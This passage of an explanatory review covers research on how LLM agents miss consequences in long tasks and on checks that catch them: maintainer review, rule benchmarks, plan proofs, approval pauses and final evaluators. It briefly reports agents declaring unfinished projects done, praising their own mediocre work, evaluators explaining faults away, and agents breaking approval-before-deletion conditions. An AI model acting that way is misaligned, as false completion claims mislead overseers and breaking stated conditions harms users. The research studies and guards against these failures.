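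The categories also describe what the agent did, not how its subtasks affected each other. In one incident taken from another study, agents kept saving large email attachments until the mail server stopped working. The researchers classify this as memory limitation, because the agents did not keep track of how much they had stored. It is also an omitted consequence, since each save was valid by itself and no check covered the total. The labelling starts from runs that failed a test, so no person or model would assign a cause to a run like the billing migration.

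### Patches that pass their tests

Someone can also review work that has passed its tests. This suits software well because many projects have maintainers, who decide whether to merge a proposed change into the shared code. Maintainers care about more than whether the change works today, since they or their colleagues will have to build on it.

METR's August 2025 *Research Update* covers 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the human developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' own tests, which it could not see, in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then examined 15 of the agent's patches, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge.

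All four passing patches included too few tests. Three lacked proper documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other weaknesses, such as code that was hard to read. One passed without fully doing what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing patch, about a third of the time the original task took. Four patches are too few for reliable percentages, and METR chose projects with strict standards.

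In March 2026 METR published a larger study with actual maintainers. Four of them reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software problems. The patches were for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

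The reviewers also assessed 47 patches written by people, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers differ, and a project's standards change, so a rejection doesn't always mean that the patch is bad. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points lower than the test scores. Without it, the gap was about 35 points, so omitting the human baseline would have overstated the gap by almost half. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

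The reasons for rejection correspond to different omissions. Some patches solved the issue but broke other code, which is an interaction or a side effect. Some were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which lowers their end-state value for the next person to edit them. Others did not actually solve the issue, so the benchmark's tests were too weak to check what they were meant to check.

METR does not conclude that agents can't write acceptable patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. Better instructions might also fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better.

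### Working code that breaks stated rules

Some of a maintainer's standards are unwritten, so an agent might break them without knowing. In *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives the rules along with the task. Typical rules require it to reproduce a bug before fixing it, change only certain files, or report which commands it ran. The benchmark has 358 tasks with about eight rules each. Some rules are also linked, for example by the order in which the agent has to satisfy them.

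Claude Opus 4.8 in the Cline harness performed best of the 19 combinations of model and harness. It followed 70.1% of the rules and produced working code for 43.6% of the tasks. It passed every checklist item, including both rules and relations, for 19.0% of the tasks. So on at least 24.6% of the tasks, the agent produced working code but broke a rule or a relation, which a benchmark that only ran the code would have missed.

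A fall as large as the one from 70.1% to 19.0% can happen even if having several rules at once makes none of them harder to follow. An agent that followed each rule 70.1% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all eight on only about 6% of tasks. The measured 19.0% is higher, probably because the failures cluster in certain tasks. Zhu and colleagues warn that the strict score depends on the length of the checklist. The score also counts some good decisions as failures, because an agent that correctly gives up the less important of two conflicting rules can't get full marks.

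Agents did best on rules about software dependencies (72.4% on average for the main set of models) and on rules that prohibited dangerous actions or limited what they could change. They did worst on rules about reporting (41.0%) and the order of work (50.1%). The finished code often shows whether an agent stayed within certain files, but not whether it reproduced the bug before fixing it. A language model judged many of the harder rules from the record of the run. Its judgments matched those of a panel of engineers on 89.4% of a sample, and tended to be more lenient than the engineers' when an agent had only partly followed a rule.

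These agents received their rules directly from the developer, without an orchestrator, so no rule could be lost in a hand-off. In the office tasks described earlier, agents never broke a condition they received directly, but each of those runs had only one decisive condition. With eight rules and a long task, even the best agent broke about three in ten of the rules.

### Agents that extend their own code

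A maintainer who rejects a patch is predicting that it will cause trouble later. Some newer benchmarks test whether patches cause such trouble by having agents continue from their own earlier work.

In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a program and then extends it several times as new requirements arrive. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later stages add other programming languages, searches by code structure and automatic corrections. An agent that writes the first version only for Python passes the first tests, but has to rewrite much of its program later. The agent can't see the future requirements, so it has to guess which design will be easy to extend. *SlopCodeBench* tested 15 models on 36 problems with 196 stages in total.

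The researchers score each stage in three ways. GPT-5.5, the best model, passed the tests of the stage's main features 66.8% of the time. It passed all of the stage's own tests 28.1% of the time, and all of those plus every test from earlier stages 14.8% of the time. So in 13.3% of stages, it passed all the new tests but failed at least one earlier test. The scores don't show whether it had broken an old feature or had never got it to work. No model completed a whole problem.

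Orlanski and colleagues also measure whether the code becomes harder to work with. Their measure of erosion uses cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a function and goes up with every added branch. Each function gets a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200, and so do the ten small ones together, so erosion is 50%. The agent then adds a feature by putting more branches into the large function, which grows to 144 lines with a complexity of 30. Its mass rises to 360 and erosion to 64%, though every test may still pass.

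Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated code rose in 75.5%. Compared with 473 open-source projects written by people, the agents' code was twice as eroded and had 2.3 times as much redundancy. Instructions to write clean code improved the first version, but the code then deteriorated just as fast.

The share of stages whose main features worked fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. These figures don't show that the erosion caused the drop, because the later stages may have been harder. To test whether it did, researchers would need to give agents the same later task with different starting code.

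### The same task from two starting points

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison using 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempted each later change twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from its own. The task, the agent and the hidden tests were the same both times, so the difference in results measures the end-state value of the agent's earlier work compared with the developers'.

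Over 1,996 such pairs, agents' solve rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. The rate was lower for all ten combinations of harness and model. When the researchers also required the tests from earlier changes to pass, the gap grew to 14.0 points.

In one sequence, the agent's first change split text into lines incorrectly and failed its hidden tests. The agent completed the next change when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it reused the faulty logic and failed.

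This pattern accounted for most of the disadvantage. Two-thirds of the time, the agents' own code already failed an earlier test when they started the next task. Only 1.9% of the tasks that began from such code ended with every test passing, which is unsurprising because nobody had told the agents about the failures or asked them to fix them. When the agents' code passed all the earlier tests and had not already solved the next task, the disadvantage disappeared, and agents did 2.7 points better from their own code, a difference small enough to be chance. Pan and colleagues conclude that the harm comes mainly from unnoticed errors, not from untidy code.

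*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) also compares how later work goes on code written by agents and by people. Across four leading coding agents and four benchmarks, the success rate fell by up to 13.1% when the agents built on other agents' code. Most of the usual measures of maintainability did not explain the drop. Subtler differences in the code's behavior, such as how it checked inputs and handled errors, predicted it better. Both studies suggest that the behavior of inherited code hinders later agents more than its appearance does.

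If so, thorough tests would be a better guide to end-state value than a measure such as erosion. However, Pan and colleagues used sequences of only three changes, and the developers' versions of those changes had a median length of 17 lines. Code that has grown through seven extensions, as in the longest *SlopCodeBench* problems, might be hard to change even if it passes every earlier test.

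## Checking plans and results against the original task

Even thorough tests of finished work come too late for consequences that nobody can undo, such as a sent email or storage that a supplier has deleted. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, sorts checks by when they happen. A check before execution can stop a bad plan before anything changes, but it needs the whole plan. A check during the run can handle plans that an agent makes as it goes, but it can't cover actions the agent hasn't proposed yet. A check at the end can use the full record, but it can't prevent harm done during the run.

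### Reviewing the whole plan

The simplest review is to give another model the original request and the plan, and ask what the request needs that no subtask covers. In the billing migration, this would probably reveal that no subtask mentions the rule about European data. But the result depends on how well the model judges plans. In *VReAct* (2026), a very small pilot study, a model that judged plans rejected all five it saw, so it couldn't help anyone choose one. The system then treated each question as a single task. That may have been for the best, since only one of the 12 runs that carried out a plan was correct, compared with 12 of the 15 runs without one.

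He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, use a proof instead of a judgment:

1. A model helps turn a company's policy into formal rules, and a person checks them clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of three sets of tasks and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules.
2. The agent writes its plan in a small programming language that specifies every tool call and the condition for every branch.
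3. A program checks that each call meets its tool's preconditions, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every possible path obeys every rule.
4. If a check fails, the agent receives an explanation and revises the plan, up to eight times.

One rule for an airline states that any call that cancels a reservation must follow a call confirming that the passenger hasn't flown yet. A similar rule could protect the attachments:

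every "switch off" must follow a search for links to the old storage that found none

This condition doesn't belong to any subtask. A classical planner's causal links protect only what a step or goal in the plan needs, whereas a written rule protects the files even if no step or goal needs them.

He et al. tested their system on 50 airline tasks, adding its parts one at a time. They counted a task as a success if the system completed it without breaking a rule.

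| Configuration | GPT-5.4 mini: success | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without checks | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| Plan checked before the run | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Ready-made plans for common procedures added | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| Every tool call also checked during the run | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Checking the plan alone made a difference of only two percentage points, or one task. Some plans never passed every check, and Oota and colleagues found that agents also depart from plans that do. Checking each tool call made most of the difference, but no configuration did this without a plan, so the results don't show how much the plan still contributed. A plan check can at least enforce later steps, such as reading a file back after writing it, which a check on the current action can't.

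The full system cost about 13 cents per airline task with GPT-5.4 mini, compared with 3 cents for the model alone, because the agent wrote a new plan at every turn. Strict rules can also stop an agent from completing tasks it otherwise would. Without the system, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of longer tasks involving files and documents, but only 11.6% were completed without breaking a rule. With the system, it completed 18.6%.

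The finding of no violations covers only written rules, and the researchers corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing their results. The proof also relies on accurate descriptions of the tools, as handwritten planning libraries do, so it could miss the invitation emails too.

### Keeping the request in view

Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, built a harness for everyday jobs such as writing reports and editing slides. It splits a request into at most six subtasks and includes the whole original request in the instructions for each one, marked "for reference only". An importing agent given these instructions would see the rule about European data even if the orchestrator had left it out of the subtask. Including the request makes each subtask's instructions a little longer. Zheng and colleagues included it in every version they tested, so their results can't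 show how much it helps.

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of repeating a condition when asking an agent to resume a task. In one of its 103 scenarios, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything, then asks it to resume after a long stretch of harmless conversation. After long conversations, GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the condition 12.4% of the time when the new request didn't repeat the condition, compared with 1.0% when it did. After a short conversation, the figure was 1.0% either way. The long conversations had only about 6,000 tokens, far below the context window's limit, so the agent still had the condition in its context but didn't apply it.

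The researchers compared remedies on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model.

| Remedy | Completed safely | Completed in breach of the condition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 31.1% |
| A general reminder | 50.5% | 28.0% |
| The exact condition restored | 76.3% | 4.3% |
| A check before each action | 77.1% | 2.1% |
| Restored condition and check | 81.2% | 1.9% |

A general reminder to respect earlier conditions is therefore a poor substitute for repeating the condition itself.

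Remembering a task's conditions doesn't guarantee a good plan. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave models household problems with hidden conditions, which a model learned of only when its plan broke them. For example, a model might have to get the wrinkles out of a suit for someone who has no iron and dislikes tools that get very hot. When all the known conditions were listed at every turn, the share of runs ending with a plan that met every condition typically rose by 5 to 15 percentage points. But for three of the four models, the share ending with a plan that met every condition and was also workable rose by less than 3 points.

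A harness can also record which requirements are still open. *Omni-Decision* (2026) compared an agent given such a record with one that reread its whole history. The record raised accuracy by about 16 points on easy tasks and 24 on harder ones, which suggests that it helps more as tasks get longer.

### Revising the plan when results change it

The simplest trigger for replanning is a failed tool call. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) had agents write a full plan and revise it only when a call returned no valid result. On questions about databases and Wikipedia, this was as accurate as planning one step at a time and used a third to a half of the tokens. But an agent that replans only after a failure misses consequences that its plan left out, as in ADaPT.

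*As Expected?* (2026) describes a more sensitive trigger. The agent writes down what it expects from each step, and the harness stops the plan if the result differs. In the migration, if the agent had written "accounts created, no messages sent", the harness would stop the plan when the log showed outgoing mail. If the agent had written only "40,000 records exported", the quick export would match and the plan would continue.

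More frequent replanning isn't necessarily better. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent replanned only when its partner's behavior contradicted its expectations. It did about as well as an agent that replanned every ten steps, with far fewer interruptions. *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) called the planning model only when a robot's progress stalled, which cut the average number of calls per run from between 57 and 110 to 2 or fewer. Runs that needed a new plan succeeded 34% to 61% of the time, depending on the robot's control model.

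A new plan can also repeat the mistake in the old one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for Alex to reply.

The researchers then had Claude analyze 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or replanning, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out any runs that succeeded because agents replanned. The results still suggest that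 a replanning prompt should have the agent identify which assumption was wrong and which other subtasks rely on it.

Revisions can also break what already worked. When Liu and colleagues told models what was weak about their failed household plans, the share of successful plans rose by about 10 points, but the share that met every condition fell by about 40 points for two open models and 20 for two commercial ones. The harness should therefore recheck every condition after any revision, not just the condition that prompted it.

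### Pausing before an action that can't be undone

A pause can be automatic, like the checks on each tool call in *SOTERIA*, or it can require a person's approval. An automatic check can combine fixed rules with a model's judgment. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) tested both on six agents, using a system that only limited each agent's permissions as the baseline. Adding both rules and a model checker reduced severe errors by 5.0 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on which agent the researchers left out of the analysis. Adding rules alone reduced them by 2.3 to 3.3 points, which could have been due to chance.

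Agents don't reliably ask for approval on their own. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, the agents asked a question in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review the work first, but in only 16% of cases where the user told them to act. The firm's request to move the records and shut down the old system sounds like an instruction to act, so the harness would have to impose the pause for approval.

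The person also needs useful evidence to review. A manager who reads "The import passed. Close the old system?" will probably approve. It would be safer to block access to the old system for a week without deleting anything, and have a clerk open some contracts and try a refund. This means paying for another week's subscription and using some of the clerk's time.

The agent needs to pause earlier to catch the invitation emails, because creating an account doesn't look irreversible. If it first imported ten customers, with an employee's address among them, the employee would receive an invitation and the problem would be discovered after only ten emails. A list of authorized writes wouldn't prompt either pause.

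### Testing the finished result

When all the subtasks in *OneDayAgent* have ended, a model combines their results into one deliverable. Another model call then compares the deliverable with the original request, with instructions to judge the files themselves rather than the agent's summary of them. If something is missing, the harness tries up to three times to repair the deliverable. In one run, the subtask for editing a slide deck failed, the check found the deck was missing, and the repair produced it.

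Zheng and colleagues tested splitting and final checking separately on 104 tasks with GLM-5.2.

| Version | Score (out of 1) | Average time | Tasks with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 27.6 minutes | 52 |
| Splitting only | 0.804 | 38.1 minutes | 54 |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 minutes | 51 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 minutes | 58 |

The final check raised the score as much as splitting did, but added about two minutes instead of ten. The differences are small enough that some could be due to chance. The version with only the final check beat the full system on 17 tasks.

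The check was lenient. It passed 95 of the 104 results at the first attempt, but only 58 earned full marks, so at least 37 of the results it passed were flawed. This is partly because the checker was instructed to reject work only for serious faults, such as an empty file or no output at all for a critical requirement.

Telling an agent to check its own work may add little, because most already do. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten agents tried to verify their work 99.5% of the time. The agents missed many errors, and when a check correctly exposed one, they fixed it only 49% of the time.

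In an early version of Anthropic's harnesses for building software over many hours, agents in later sessions tended to see the existing progress and declare the project finished, according to a summary of *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*. Anthropic addressed this with a file that turned the request into a list of features. ZenML reports that one project's list had over 200 features, each with test steps and marked as failing until it passed.

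A version from March 2026 has three agents. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the program, and an evaluator clicks through it as a user would. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agree on written criteria for "done"; one stage had 27. A single agent was also asked for a tool for making video games, but the characters in its version didn't respond to the controls because the parts weren't properly connected. The three agents produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. The comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed, because it covers only one request and the planner had also made the project more ambitious.

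Anthropic later removed parts of the harness one at a time. With Claude Opus 4.6, the generator no longer needed the work divided into stages and ran coherently for over two hours. Without the planner, it built fewer features. The evaluator, now used only at the end, still caught gaps in a music program, such as a record button that recorded nothing. On tasks the model could already do reliably, the evaluator was an unnecessary expense. These are an engineer's judgments rather than measurements, but they fit what Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns: each part of a harness compensates for an assumed weakness in the model and can become outdated as models improve.

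### What each check would catch in the migration

| Check | Attachments | Payment history | European data | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the plan | If the reviewer knows that closure deletes the files | If someone mentions refunds | Yes | If the reviewer reads how the import creates accounts |
| Request included in every subtask | No | No | Probably | No |
| Replanning after a surprise | If the import reports where the links point | No | If the import reports where the data went | If a trial import comes first |
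| Pause before the switch-off | If a clerk opens files with the old system blocked | If a clerk tries a refund | Yes, but the data has already left Europe | Too late |
| Final test after the switch-off | Too late | Too late | Yes, but the data has already left Europe | Too late |

The final test should run before the switch-off, while the firm can still go back. Of the four omissions, the European rule is the easiest to catch because it is the only one the firm put in its request. The checker has to infer the other three requirements or learn them from someone else.

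### When the checker shares the mistake

A checker that relies on the planner's account of the task will approve the planner's mistakes. Anthropic's evaluator tested the game maker against a 16-feature specification that the planner had written from one sentence. If the planner had misread that sentence, the evaluator would have tested the game maker against the misreading. Wang and colleagues found actual cases of this problem. A checker approved something wrong in 44 of their failed runs, and in six of those the fault began with a garbled hand-off, after which the checker could approve a good answer to the wrong question.

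Anthropic found that agents praised their own mediocre work, and that it was easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the agent doing the work self-critical. At first, the evaluator still approved work after finding real faults and explaining them away. Correcting this took several rounds of changes to the evaluator's instructions.

A reviewer running on a different model from the agent might miss different errors. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks, so one of those models could probably catch many of another's mistakes. The radiology study tested this by using Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the checker instead of the agent's own model. Severe errors fell by 2.1 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 10.0 to a rise of 5.9,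 so the result is inconclusive.

When a reviewer checks for omitted consequences, the information it receives probably matters more than which model it uses. Any model that receives only the orchestrator's plan will struggle to find a rule the plan leaves out. The checker in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) compares the user's words with the values the agent used, where those values came from, and what the tool returned. It outputs "unknown" when evidence is missing. If the import's result doesn't mention a storage location, an "unknown" would give the firm a reason to check the location.

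### Asking the user

The user can supply requirements that no document contains, but agents rarely ask for them. On the information-finding tasks in *PersonaCUABench*, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a clarifying question more than 5% of the time. Of the 609 questions asked across all models, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, and 53% were about one the user had already stated.

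The benefit of asking questions depends on what is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that getting answers would raise agents' success by about 15 points for unclear goals, 8 for unclear background information, and 3 for unclear constraints. Even with the answers, agents would comply with the constraints only 30.1% of the time. Models also differ in how well they use the chance to ask. In *LHAW* (2026), researchers removed information from long software tasks and let agents question the user. GPT-5.2 solved 91% of the tasks within three attempts, a gain of 22 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 79%.

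Asking more questions often doesn't help. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask only questions that were relevant and that the user could answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate on software tasks with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

In the migration, an agent can ask "Who will still need something from the old system after it closes?" before it has noticed any problem. "Should I copy the attachments?" is also a good question, but the agent would think of it only after noticing the problem with the attachments. The clerks would probably mention both the contracts and the old payments, but they would be less likely to mention the invitation emails. The agent could find out about those from the new system's manual or a trial import.
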